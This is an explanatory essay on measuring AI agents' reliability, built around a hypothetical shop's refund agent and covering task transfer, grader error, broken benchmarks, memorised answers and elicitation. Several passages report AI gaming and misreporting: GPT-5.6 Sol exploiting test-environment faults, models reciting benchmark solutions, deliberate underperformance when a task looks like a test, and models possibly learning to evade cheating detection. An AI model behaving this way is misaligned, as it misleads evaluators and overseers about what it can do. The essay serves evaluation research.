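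Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that a particular agent can do the new task. If five agents score 91%, 93%, 95%, 97% and 99% on refunds, and 41%, 43%, 45%, 47% and 49% on warranty claims, the correlation is 1, yet none can do warranty work reliably. This can happen because the correlation between two benchmarks in the formula doesn't depend on their average scores $\mu_j$.

Epoch AI accounts for the average by fitting a curve for each benchmark that converts a model's general capability index into an expected score. The shop could do the same for warranty claims, but only after testing several other models on them. The curve would not capture $e_{ij}$, the part specific to each system. Suppose general ability explains 64% of the variation in agents' warranty scores, which have a standard deviation of 10 points. Predictions based on an agent's exact general ability would still typically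 be off by about 6 points. That is accurate enough for choosing which agents to test first, but not for deciding whether an agent exceeds the shop's break-even rate of 95.2%.

### Predicting success from what a task demands

A prediction can be more precise if it accounts for what each case requires. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for rating the demands of a question. They include logical reasoning, finding relevant information, knowledge of several fields, how unusual the question is and how long it would take a competent person. Each scale starts at 0 for no demand, and the rubric describes levels up to "5 or above".

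GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people on a sample. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 language models on the questions. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, provided that no other demand is higher. For example, Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural science, which means that it answered somewhat more than half of the level-4 questions correctly.

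The ratings also showed that some benchmarks measured more than their names suggest, and others less. A set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning was also considerably demanding on nearly every other scale. Several benchmarks of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly distinguish a good model from a very good one.

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple statistical predictor that takes a question's ratings, together with how easy the answer is to guess, and estimates the model's chance of success. They tested the predictors on questions held out of training in three ways:

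| Held out of training | Discrimination (AUROC) | Average calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Individual questions | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Whole tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

AUROC is the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so guessing scores 0.5. The calibration error is the average gap between the predicted chances and how often the model succeeded. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question text predicted as well as the demand ratings on individual questions, but worse on unfamiliar tasks and much worse on unfamiliar benchmarks. The demand ratings therefore captured something that carried over to new tasks, though less so when those tasks were less like the old ones.

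A vendor could use the same idea for warranty claims. Suppose 85% of them demand no more than ordinary refunds do, and the agent gets 99% of such cases right. The other 15% require it to judge from a description whether the customer caused the damage, and its results on similarly demanding questions suggest a success rate of 60%. The predicted overall rate is then

$$0.85 \times 0.99 + 0.15 \times 0.60 = 93\% .$$

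This is more informative than assuming that an agent that scores 99% on refunds will also score 99% on warranty claims, and it shows where to expect failures. It still requires a complete list of demands. If the agent also has trouble with the serial number register, and nobody rated that demand, the prediction will be too high.

The method's published accuracy wouldn't be enough to support a claim of 99% success either, because its average calibration error of 2 to 4 points is larger than the 1% failure rate that such a claim allows. The most advanced model in the study was OpenAI's o1, which is long out of date, and the models answered text questions rather than working through tasks as agents.

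### New tools and unfamiliar code

A change of tools can make a task much harder for an AI system even when a person would barely notice the change. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons for nine benchmarks. The best models had 50% horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on software tasks, science questions and mathematics contests. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when agents had to work through web pages or a graphical desktop.

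The interface may explain part of the difference. In OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, inaccurate mouse clicks featured in 75% of the failed examples its developers examined. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where agents could read the underlying structure of web pages instead of looking at images. For the shop, replacing a database connection with a website could therefore matter more than changing the goods it sells.

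These estimates are much rougher than METR's main results. For some benchmarks, METR had only an overall score and had to assume how steeply success falls with task length. The models are also old, and computer use was improving about as fast as software work, so the gap may be a different size today. Differences between fields may persist, however, because some fields progressed faster than others. Tesla's self-driving system took about 20 months to double its horizon, while the horizon on a mathematics contest doubled in about three months.

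Unfamiliar content can lower scores too. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 programming problems, some of which would take a professional hours or days. The public problems come from open-source projects, and the commercial ones from start-ups' private code. At the launch in September 2025, Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) reported that GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public problems and 14.9% of the commercial ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 17.8%.

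Scale AI, which built the benchmark, presents the commercial results as a better measure of how well models generalise to new code, but the commercial problems are different from the public ones and may be harder. On some repositories in the benchmark, every model solved fewer than 10% of the problems, while on others some models solved more than 50%, so the choice of repositories alone could shift the average by several points. With 731 public problems and 276 commercial ones, chance would produce a gap as large as Claude's about 8% of the time, even if the problems were independent. GPT-5's gap is harder to attribute to chance. Neither model is current, so the results are better evidence that such gaps can occur than of how large they are now.

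### Can it apply a rule that it can state?

When the shop trains a new clerk, it might ask her to explain the warranty policy. If she explains it correctly, she can probably apply it, because people misunderstand rules in only a few ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and write faulty haikus. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because a few well-chosen questions are enough to rule out every misunderstanding a person is likely to have. The same questions are a valid test for a language model only if it misunderstands things in the same ways as people.

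To find out, they asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. The models then had to recognise examples of the concepts, produce their own and edit given ones. After a correct definition, they still misclassified more than a quarter of the examples and failed 40% of the tasks in writing and 40% of those in editing. (The published failure rate for classification is 55%, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled it so that guessing would score 100%.)

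They call this pattern potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. They give examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't give people the whole test for comparison. Some people who can define a Pareto optimum would also struggle to construct one under unusual constraints, so part of the gap may arise because constructing an example is harder than defining the concept.

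The best-known models in that test, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and it isn't obvious that newer models would fail in the same way. But reasoning before answering didn't reliably fix the problem in two of the paper's other experiments. In one, models had to produce an example of a concept and later say whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, and o3-mini, which reasons before answering, less than 2%. In the other, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, then answered them and graded their own answers. The answer or the grade was wrong 33% of the time for o3-mini and 23% for GPT-4o.

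Testers can also change a familiar rule to find out whether a model applies rules or repeats what it has seen. For example, they can ask for sums in base nine, where 8 + 5 is written as 14. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) compared models on ordinary tasks and on versions with altered rules, and checked separately whether they had understood the alteration. GPT-4 usually had, but it still did substantially worse on the altered versions. In most cases, the models did better than guessing, so they had some general skill, but it was weaker than their ordinary scores suggested. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes similar failures in models with further training on reasoning. When a problem stated an unusual premise, these models tended to ignore it and rely on what they had memorised.

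The shop can easily run this kind of test by giving the refund agent a policy with a 23-day limit. Few shops have such a limit, so an agent that still approves a return on day 27 is probably applying a more common limit instead of the policy it was given.

There is also some evidence from current models. In October 2026, *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on retrograde chess, in which the solver works out what must have happened earlier in a game to produce a given position. The rules of chess are explicit and familiar, but the solver has to apply them backwards. In two attempts at each of 12 problems, Astra failed to produce the required answer 22 out of 24 times without tools and 18 out of 24 times when it could run code. It rejected histories that were possible and treated pieces that were temporarily in the way as permanent obstacles.

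Pricope suspects that the web contains too few worked explanations of retrograde chess problems for models to learn from. If so, models that contribute to research mathematics can still lack a skill that seems closely related. But these problems are hard for people too, so the low scores may reflect difficulty rather than poor transfer. Telling these causes apart would require comparing the 12 problems with equally hard ones that have many published solutions.

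### What people expect after one good answer

Someone at the shop will probably watch the agent answer a few emails and then decide which others to give it. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people make such judgements. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

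For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's expectations about the other. This was often sensible, since a correct answer about a television comedy shouldn't make anyone more confident about arithmetic. But some reasonable-sounding inferences were wrong. For example, people who saw a model correctly work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could do basic arithmetic, and Llama-2 70B then got the arithmetic wrong.

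These mistakes can leave users worse off with a more capable system. Suppose an agent handles 900 refunds with 99% success, and staff answer 100 warranty claims. The shop, as usual, gains 5 dollars per correct reply and loses 100 dollars per wrong one, so the agent earns it 3,555 dollars. A better agent handles refunds equally well and can also answer the 40 warranty claims that involve phones. The manager sees it answer one phone claim perfectly and gives it all 100 warranty claims. It gets the other 60 wrong, and the shop loses 2,245 dollars overall.

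Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models. They trained a small language model, BERT, on the participants' judgements and used it to predict what people would expect from each model. They then scored how well those expectations matched each model's actual answers, varying the penalty for trusting a wrong answer. GPT-4 scored best when users were willing to rely on a model they thought at least 50% likely to be right, but worst when they required 99%.

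The result at 99% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the eight models' scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and the researchers estimated them from 500 sampled pairs of questions. At a threshold of 95%, about the shop's break-even rate, GPT-4 was in the middle of the group. Still, the study shows that GPT-4's large advantage at low stakes disappeared at high stakes. The study measured what people expected of unnamed models in 2024 after seeing a single answer, and people with more experience of AI may judge differently now.

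### Testing a prediction about new tasks

The shop can test transfer by having the vendor commit to predictions. Before the test, they agree on a list of neighbouring tasks, the predicted success rate on each, and how far below that rate a result may fall. The shop keeps the test emails private. If the vendor could practise on them, good results would show that the agent can learn warranty claims, but not that its refund score predicted success on them. The agent gets the documents and tools each new task requires but is otherwise unchanged.

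With 300 emails per task, the results might look like this:

| Neighbouring task | Predicted | Observed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refunds on furniture | 98% | 98.3% |
| Refunds under a 14-day policy | 98% | 97% |
| Refunds through a website | 95% | 81% |
| Warranty claims | 93% | 91% |

The predictions are off by an average of 4.3 points. Predicting 99% for every task would have been off by an average of 7.2 points, so the vendor knows something about where the agent will have trouble. Chance could easily explain the small shortfalls under the 14-day policy and on warranty claims, but not the 14-point miss on the website.

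Four tasks are too few to show that the vendor's predictions can be trusted in general, because each neighbouring task counts as one case, no matter how many emails it contains. Under the zero-failure rule, the shop would need 14 tasks without a miss to show that predictions hold for at least 80% of neighbouring tasks. It would have to choose the tasks at random from a list of plausible neighbours, since a vendor would prefer the ones that look easy. It would also need a generous margin for chance, because if each correct prediction had a 5% chance of looking like a miss, a vendor who was right about all 14 would still appear wrong at least once about half the time.

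A shop that only wants to add warranty claims doesn't need such a broad result. It can test the agent on those claims and use the result directly. In this example the agent gets 91% right, which is below the break-even rate of 95.2%. The prediction is still useful because it identified claims about possible misuse as the likely weak point. If most of the failures do involve possible misuse, the shop can send those claims to staff and test the agent again on the rest.

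## How do we know that a recorded success is real?

A success rate counts the attempts that a grader passed, and graders make mistakes. If the refund agent really is 99% correct, it gets one reply in a hundred wrong, so a grader that misjudges two replies in a hundred makes more mistakes than the agent.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect grader

Suppose a grader passes a share $s$ of correct replies and a share $f$ of wrong ones. If the agent's true success rate is $p$, the observed rate is

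$$q = p\,s + (1-p)\,f .$$

Imagine a grading program that passes 98% of correct replies and 10% of wrong ones. It might fail a correct reply because the agent paid a refund in two parts and the program looked for a single payment. A 99% agent then scores

$$0.99 \times 0.98 + 0.01 \times 0.10 = 97.1\% .$$

This grader marks about 29 of every 1,000 replies as failures, but 20 of those 29 are correct. Even a perfect agent would score only 98%, so no number of test emails could support the vendor's claim unless the shop corrected for the grader's errors.

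A tester who knows $s$ and $f$ can make the correction by solving for $p$:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f} .$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It corrects the score of 97.1% to 99%, but only if the tester knows $s$ very accurately. If the grader actually passes 99% of correct replies, the same score means that 97.9% of the agent's replies are correct. If the grader passes 97%, the formula gives slightly more than 100%. To measure $s$ to within half a percentage point, the shop would need about 3,000 replies that it already knows to be correct.

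A lenient grader can also hide failures. If it passes every correct reply and half of the wrong ones, an agent that succeeds 98% of the time appears to succeed 99% of the time. When real successes are rare, leniency can make most of the recorded successes false. If a system finds a valid proof in one attempt out of a hundred, and the grader accepts every valid proof and 2% of invalid ones, about two-thirds of the recorded successes are false.

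Repeated attempts magnify both kinds of error. If the grader's errors are independent, a perfect agent has an 82% chance of passing ten times in a row when $s$ is 98%, and an agent that never succeeds has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts when $f$ is 10%.

### Tests that reject correct work

SWE-bench Verified shows how easily a test can reject a correct fix. Each of its problems comes from a fix made to an open-source project. The AI system reads a description of the fault and changes the code, and a program then runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. Those tests may depend on details of the developers' fix that another correct fix doesn't share.

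OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the description didn't. For example, one test called a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description didn't cover. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical routine, but its tests covered three.

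The 59.4% applies only to the 27.6% of the benchmark's problems that o3 often failed. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, not counting any faulty problems that OpenAI didn't audit. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty problems could account for most of the remaining failures. Three experts had checked each problem in 2024 to remove this kind of fault.

Evaluators run different subsets of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which labels the benchmark "Flawed", uses 484 of them, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI could run only 477 when it tested o3 and o4-mini. A system that solves 70% of 477 problems could score from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500.

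OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and then audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

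Systems can pass some broken tasks. If the broken 30% were all impossible, no system could score above 70%, but the best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that incomplete repairs pass. A system can also pass an overly strict test by happening to choose the same details as the developers. So the shop can't add the broken tasks back to a system's score as if they were all unfair failures.

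### Tests that accept inadequate work

A program that checks only the refund amount will pass an AI system that refunds the right amount but tells the customer that the shop has declined the request. Software tests leave out much more, such as whether other programmers can understand and maintain the code.

METR (2026) asked four maintainers, who decide which changes an open-source project accepts, to review 296 changes that AI agents had written for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy, but some failed to fix the reported fault or broke something else.

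The adjustment was large because the maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68. The resulting rates were still, on average, 24 percentage points below the adjusted rates from the tests. Dividing by 0.68 is equivalent to using the correction formula with $s = 68\%$ and $f = 0$, so it assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accepted 10% of bad changes, a raw acceptance rate of 34% would mean that 41% of the agents' changes were good, instead of 50%.

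METR leaves open the possibility that the models could write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR also expects that better prompts could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

To see how often tests reject good work, we can also use the maintainers' reviews of changes that had failed the tests in METR's study. These covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found a valid change for only one. With so few problems, the true share with a wrongly rejected change could be as high as 19%. OpenAI's audit, which this seems to contradict, concentrated on problems that a strong model kept failing. It also counted tests that could reject a correct repair, while METR counted correct repairs that the tests had actually rejected.

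An earlier comparison found an even larger gap between tests and human review. According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 programming tasks. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the results by hand, including four that had passed, and judged none of them ready to use. They estimated that the passing results needed an average of 26 minutes of further work, about a third of the 1.3 hours that people had taken on average to do the original tasks.

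### Wrong answer keys and answers seen in training

If the shop grades the agent against what its staff did with last year's emails, the staff's mistakes become part of the answer key. The staff were right 97% of the time, so 3% of the key is wrong. A perfect agent could score only about 97%, while an agent that learned to copy the staff's mistakes could score 100%.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised questions from 15 popular benchmarks and found widespread errors in the answer keys. Such errors can hide a system's failures, because a developer who knows that about 5% of the key's answers are wrong may treat a score of 95% as perfect. When the researchers tested leading models on the revised questions, the models still failed some simple ones, including school mathematics problems.

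A system that does well on questions with faulty keys or tests may have seen the answers in training. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that its staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning included, from memory, the software release that introduced it.

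To see how much models could recall, OpenAI then had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each problem. All three reproduced parts of some problem descriptions or the developers' repairs word for word. This shows that they had seen at least some of the benchmark, but not how much that raised their scores, because a model that can recite a repair might also have been able to work it out without having seen it.

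Even partial exposure can change a buyer's decision. Suppose 30% of the shop's test emails were in the agent's training data, and the agent gets all of those right but only 94% of new ones. It scores 95.8% on the test, above the shop's break-even rate of 95.2%, but the shop would lose money using it on new emails.

### When the system exploits the test

A system can also get a high score by exploiting a fault in the test. The Decoder describes how a small coding model, IQuest-Coder, outscored much larger ones on SWE-bench because the test environment mistakenly contained the solutions. In the shop's test, the order database might still contain the refunds that staff paid last year, so the agent could copy the amounts without reading the policy.

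METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. The estimated 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted those attempts:

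| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts them as failures, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't significantly ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

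How to count the tasks on which an agent cheated depends on the claim. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks honestly, fails ten honestly and cheats on 30. If the claim is that the agent does the work as instructed, its success rate is 60%, because it didn't do the other 40 tasks. If the claim is about what it could do honestly, the rate is between 60% and 90%. Leaving out the 30 tasks gives 86%, which is too high if the agent cheats mainly on tasks it can't solve. The tester can narrow the range by fixing the fault that allowed the cheating and running those tasks again.

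METR thinks that the wording of the task and the harness's prompts can also affect how often a model cheats, so the same model may cheat less in other settings.

### A model as the grader

No program can recognise every acceptable way to write an email, so testers often use a language model as the grader. In ShellBench, the benchmark of everyday tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol graded most attempts by checking them against a list of criteria. To check its grading, Koc and colleagues took a sample of 290 decisions, each about a single criterion, and asked people to make the same decisions without seeing the model's verdicts. The people gave a clear verdict on 278, and the model's verdict matched theirs on 250 of those (89.9%).

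The model's pass verdicts were more trustworthy than its fail verdicts. The human graders confirmed 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 failures. On safety criteria, they confirmed 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 failures, so some answers it marked as unsafe were probably acceptable.

Agreement on single criteria doesn't show how often the grader is right about a whole attempt, which passes only if it meets every criterion. The typical task has seven or eight criteria. If the grader wrongly failed 2% of the criteria that an attempt met, and its errors were independent, it would fail 15% of perfect attempts at a task with eight criteria. Koc and colleagues didn't have people grade whole attempts.

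### Which of these rates answers "can it do the task?"

Even a grader that applies every criterion correctly can give a misleading result if the criteria don't match what the user needs. In one ShellBench task, the user asks for a restaurant that suits a group of friends. The agent has to notice, for instance, that one restaurant is closed for a private event despite an old listing that shows it as open. The user also asks for the exact files behind the decision on budget and timing. Across all models and harnesses, the 531 attempts had these results:

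| What counts as success | Successes | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The right restaurant | 522 | 98.3% |
| Every criterion except naming the sources | 483 | 91.0% |
| All nine criteria | 152 | 28.6% |

In 331 attempts, the only error was not naming the right sources. The strict grader gave these attempts the same result as one that chose a closed restaurant.

For someone who only wants to know where to eat, 98.3% is the most relevant figure. But the user asked for the files, and the recommendation is harder to check without them. The 28.6% therefore measures how often the agents did everything the user asked, provided that the required files are the ones the user would want to see. A missing file name matters less to a user who can easily ask a follow-up question than to one who has to justify the choice to a manager.

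These rates combine attempts from 12 models, so none of them describes a particular system. The harness also affected whether agents named their sources. With GPT-6.1 Sol, eight of nine attempts in Codex failed only on sources, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw.

The choice of criteria changed success rates and rankings across the benchmark. When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria about sources and outdated information, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 62.5% to 74.7%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 21.1% to 44.6%. Codex moved from fourth place among the harnesses to first. A vendor who chose the criteria after seeing the results could therefore make a system look much better without changing it.

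The names of criteria can mislead too. Agents often failed the safety criterion about collecting a child from school, but an answer that didn't mention the child also failed. Koc and colleagues judged that an omission was enough to fail six of the ten safety criteria that agents failed most often in the public tasks. Failures on these criteria therefore partly reflect incomplete answers rather than dangerous ones.

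The shop testing the refund agent can avoid some of this confusion by setting the criteria before the test and reporting separate rates. It might find that the agent pays the right sum 99.4% of the time, but pays the right sum and explains it correctly only 98% of the time. The vendor's claim includes the explanation, so the shop would judge the claim by the second rate.

### Checking the grader

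The most direct remedy is to have people check a sample of the grader's decisions, including passes. If a share $a$ of recorded successes is real, and a share $b$ of recorded failures was actually correct, the true success rate is

$$p = q\,a + (1-q)\,b .$$

This correction uses decisions from the same test, so the tester doesn't have to assume, as with the earlier correction, that the grader makes the same errors on other replies. For ShellBench's safety criteria, the model's pass rate was 94.0%, and the formula gives 93.1% using the human graders' verdicts. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out in the average, although the estimate depends on a check of only 17 failures.

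When an agent is very reliable, errors among the passes are hard to find. Suppose the grader passes 971 of 1,000 replies. Staff recheck all 29 recorded failures and find that 20 were correct, which raises the success rate to 99.1%. They also recheck 300 of the passes and find no errors. At 95% confidence, up to eight of the other passes could be wrong, so the agent's success rate on these emails could be as low as 98.3%. To rule that out, staff would have to read most of the remaining passes, and the automatic grader would save them little work.

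Using several graders can reduce errors. If three graders each pass 98% of correct replies and 10% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent, a majority vote passes 99.9% of correct replies and 2.8% of wrong ones. But three graders that use the same faulty answer key will make the same mistakes. Combining models from different developers, which Koc and colleagues mention as an option, wouldn't prevent those mistakes.

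Keeping a test secret prevents developers from training on it, but it also prevents outsiders from finding its faults. The engineers in OpenAI's audits could find faulty tests only because they could read them. ShellBench's developers compromised by setting aside 20 of the 100 tasks for public release. Hiding the tests from the system doesn't stop it from looking up a solution. In METR's 2025 comparison, the agent couldn't see the tests, but in several attempts it found the original developers' solution online. METR excluded those attempts.

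New cases are the best protection against answers the agent saw in training. The shop can use emails that arrive after the vendor has stopped changing the agent. But nobody has yet checked the answer key for these new cases, so staff should agree on the right outcome for each email before they see the agent's reply.

Publishing transcripts of attempts lets other people look for cheating and grading errors, though the shop would have to remove its customers' personal details first. Even METR can't read every transcript closely, so it uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious attempts, which several people then review. These methods catch only cheating that leaves recognisable traces. METR warns that if future models show much less misbehaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave well.

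### Work that graders can't judge

Many jobs have no clear standard that a program could check. METR gives the example of software documentation, whose quality is hard to test automatically. It also suggests that AI systems may be better at automatically graded tasks, because developers increasingly train models on them. If so, a benchmark made up of such tasks will overstate how well a system does the rest of the job.

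Suppose the shop asks the agent for plans to reduce returns. Managers approve 80% of good plans and 70% of bad ones, because both kinds are well written and sound sensible. The approval rate will be between 70% and 80%, whatever the agent's true success rate. In a test of 300 plans, the approval rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The correction formula divides this by the difference between $s$ and $f$, which is 0.1, so the estimate of the true success rate has a standard error of about 25 points. If managers approved good and bad plans equally often, the formula would divide by zero, and the approval rate would contain no information about whether the plans were good.

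More plans would reduce the standard error, but better grading would reduce it much faster. Managers can ask the agent to state its sources and calculations and then check those separately, although a plan with correct figures may still be a bad idea. They can also add mistakes to some plans and count how many they notice, but real mistakes may be subtler, so this test may overstate how well they judge plans. For some work they can wait for the outcome, but the number of returns next year will also depend on what the shop sells and who buys it.

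AI systems can help people grade difficult work. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, agents ran tests and inspected the code before a researcher decided whether a task was broken. The largest disagreement between this agent-assisted review and the engineers' review was about tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agent-assisted review found it in 4.1%. OpenAI interprets this gap as a sign that the agent-assisted review was conservative. The gap also suggests that graders who rely on AI help may overlook incomplete work.

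Where experts disagree, a claim of 99% success may be impossible to test. If maintainers accept only 68% of changes that their own projects have already adopted, a single maintainer's verdicts can't show that 99% of an agent's changes are good enough. The vendor can instead make a narrower claim, such as that the agent's changes fix the reported fault and pass all existing tests. A program could check much of that, but the claim would leave out readability and style, which maintainers also care about.

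## What does a failed test prove?

Even when a grader correctly records a failure, the failure may have little to do with what the model can do. Suppose the refund agent gets 12 of 300 test emails wrong. An agent with a true success rate of 99% would make seven or more mistakes in only about 3% of such tests, so 12 mistakes are strong evidence against the vendor's claim of 99%. That claim is about one combination of model, harness, instructions and budget, and the shop can turn the agent down without knowing why it failed. But the 12 mistakes are weak evidence that nobody could get 99% from this model, because better instructions or more time might raise its success rate.

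One genuine success, by contrast, shows that a model can do a task in at least one setup. This asymmetry matters most for dangerous tasks, because developers and governments use failed tests as evidence that a model is safe.

### How much a run of failures rules out

Even in a single setup, repeated failures leave room for success. If a model fails all $n$ independent attempts at a simulated cyberattack, its success rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

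$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} ,$$

which is 26% for ten attempts and about 1% for 300. At exactly that rate, an attacker who also makes $n$ attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show that the attacker's chance is below 5%, the evaluator has to make about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker will, and see them all fail.

A failure is convincing only if the test is what Sunehag calls complete, meaning that everything that meets the goal passes. A pass is convincing if the test is sound, meaning that everything that passes meets the goal. The faulty coding tests described earlier rejected some correct repairs, so failing them didn't show that a model couldn't repair the code. Sunehag shows that if no permitted input gets a system without randomness to pass a complete test within a given amount of work, the system can't meet the goal within those limits. In practice, no evaluator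 can try every prompt, and the result doesn't rule out success with more work.

### Other explanations for a failure

Before concluding that a model lacks an ability, an evaluator has to rule out several other causes:

| Possible cause | Example in the refund test | How to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken task | The order is missing from the test database | Ask a person to do the task with the same information and tools |
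| Missing or faulty tool | The order lookup returns a blank page | Repeat the agent's tool calls by hand |
| Too few tokens or too little time | The attempt stops before the agent replies | See where attempts end, then raise the limit |
| Refusal | The agent replies that it isn't allowed to handle money | Count refusals separately, then change the instructions or train the model further |
| Weak instructions | Nobody told the agent today's date | Try other instructions on separate emails |
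| Deliberate underperformance | The agent does worse when an email looks like a test | Train the model on correct examples and test it again |

METR's (2024) guidelines for evaluators distinguish failures by how easy they are to fix. "Spurious" failures have easy fixes that would help on almost any task, such as repairing a harness that cuts off the end of the instructions. "Real" failures have no obvious fix, for example when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. "Tradeoffs" are failures whose fix could hurt performance on other tasks. For example, an agent that runs out of tokens because it checks every step could check less, but it might then miss mistakes on other tasks.

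According to METR, spurious failures are usually recognisable to a careful person without expertise in the task, and they repeat the same mistake in the same direction. If an agent always underestimates how long a job will take, one more sentence in its instructions may be enough to fix this, but the problem is probably harder if its estimates err in both directions.

A model can also fail before it reaches the part of the task the test is meant to measure. AISI's Cooling Tower simulation tests whether a model can attack the technology that controls industrial equipment. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview couldn't complete it, but AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. So the failure didn't show that the model was bad at attacking industrial technology.

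### Looking for a better setup

Elicitation, the search for a system's best performance, needs two separate sets of tasks. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators give the model good tools, run it on a development set, read the failed attempts and try to fix their causes. They can stop once they have dealt with every major cause, or with the five most important if new kinds of failure keep appearing. They then run the system on a test set. If it does much better on the development set than on the test set, they have probably tuned the setup too closely to the development tasks.

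Suppose the shop does this after the agent gets only 81% of refunds right when it has to enter them through a website. Staff read the 57 failures and find that in 40 of them the agent gave up because a page loaded slowly. The vendor tells the agent to wait longer, tries the change on some development emails and freezes the setup. The agent then gets 94% of 300 new emails right. The first test understated what the model could do, but the new result is still below the shop's break-even rate of 95.2%.

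The shop needs new emails for the second test because rerunning only the failures would give the agent extra chances and inflate the score. METR allows evaluators to fix spurious failures on the test set and rerun them, or even count them as successes. That makes sense when testing whether a model could be dangerous, since overestimating its abilities is usually safer than underestimating them. The same rule would be too generous to a vendor who claims 99%.

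METR described its guidelines as "reasoned guesses" and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them. Its current time-horizon measurements follow a similar order. METR chooses a harness using a small development set, runs the model on the larger test set and then checks whether it had enough tokens. This process usually takes at least one or two weeks. The guidelines also recommend having another team try to improve the score later. If that team succeeds easily, the first evaluators stopped too early.

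### Raising the budget until scores level off

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times larger than is typical for benchmarks. When the record of an attempt grew too long for the model to read at once, the test harness replaced the earlier part with a summary. Models could also revise and resubmit their answers. The study included cybersecurity results from other models, the newest being Claude Mythos Preview.

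AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarises how much difference the budget made:

| Tasks | Budget | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software engineering (TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-bench Pro) | From 1 to 10 million tokens | Performance rose by about 25% |
| Mathematics and academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | From 1 to 5 million tokens | Performance rose by about 22% |
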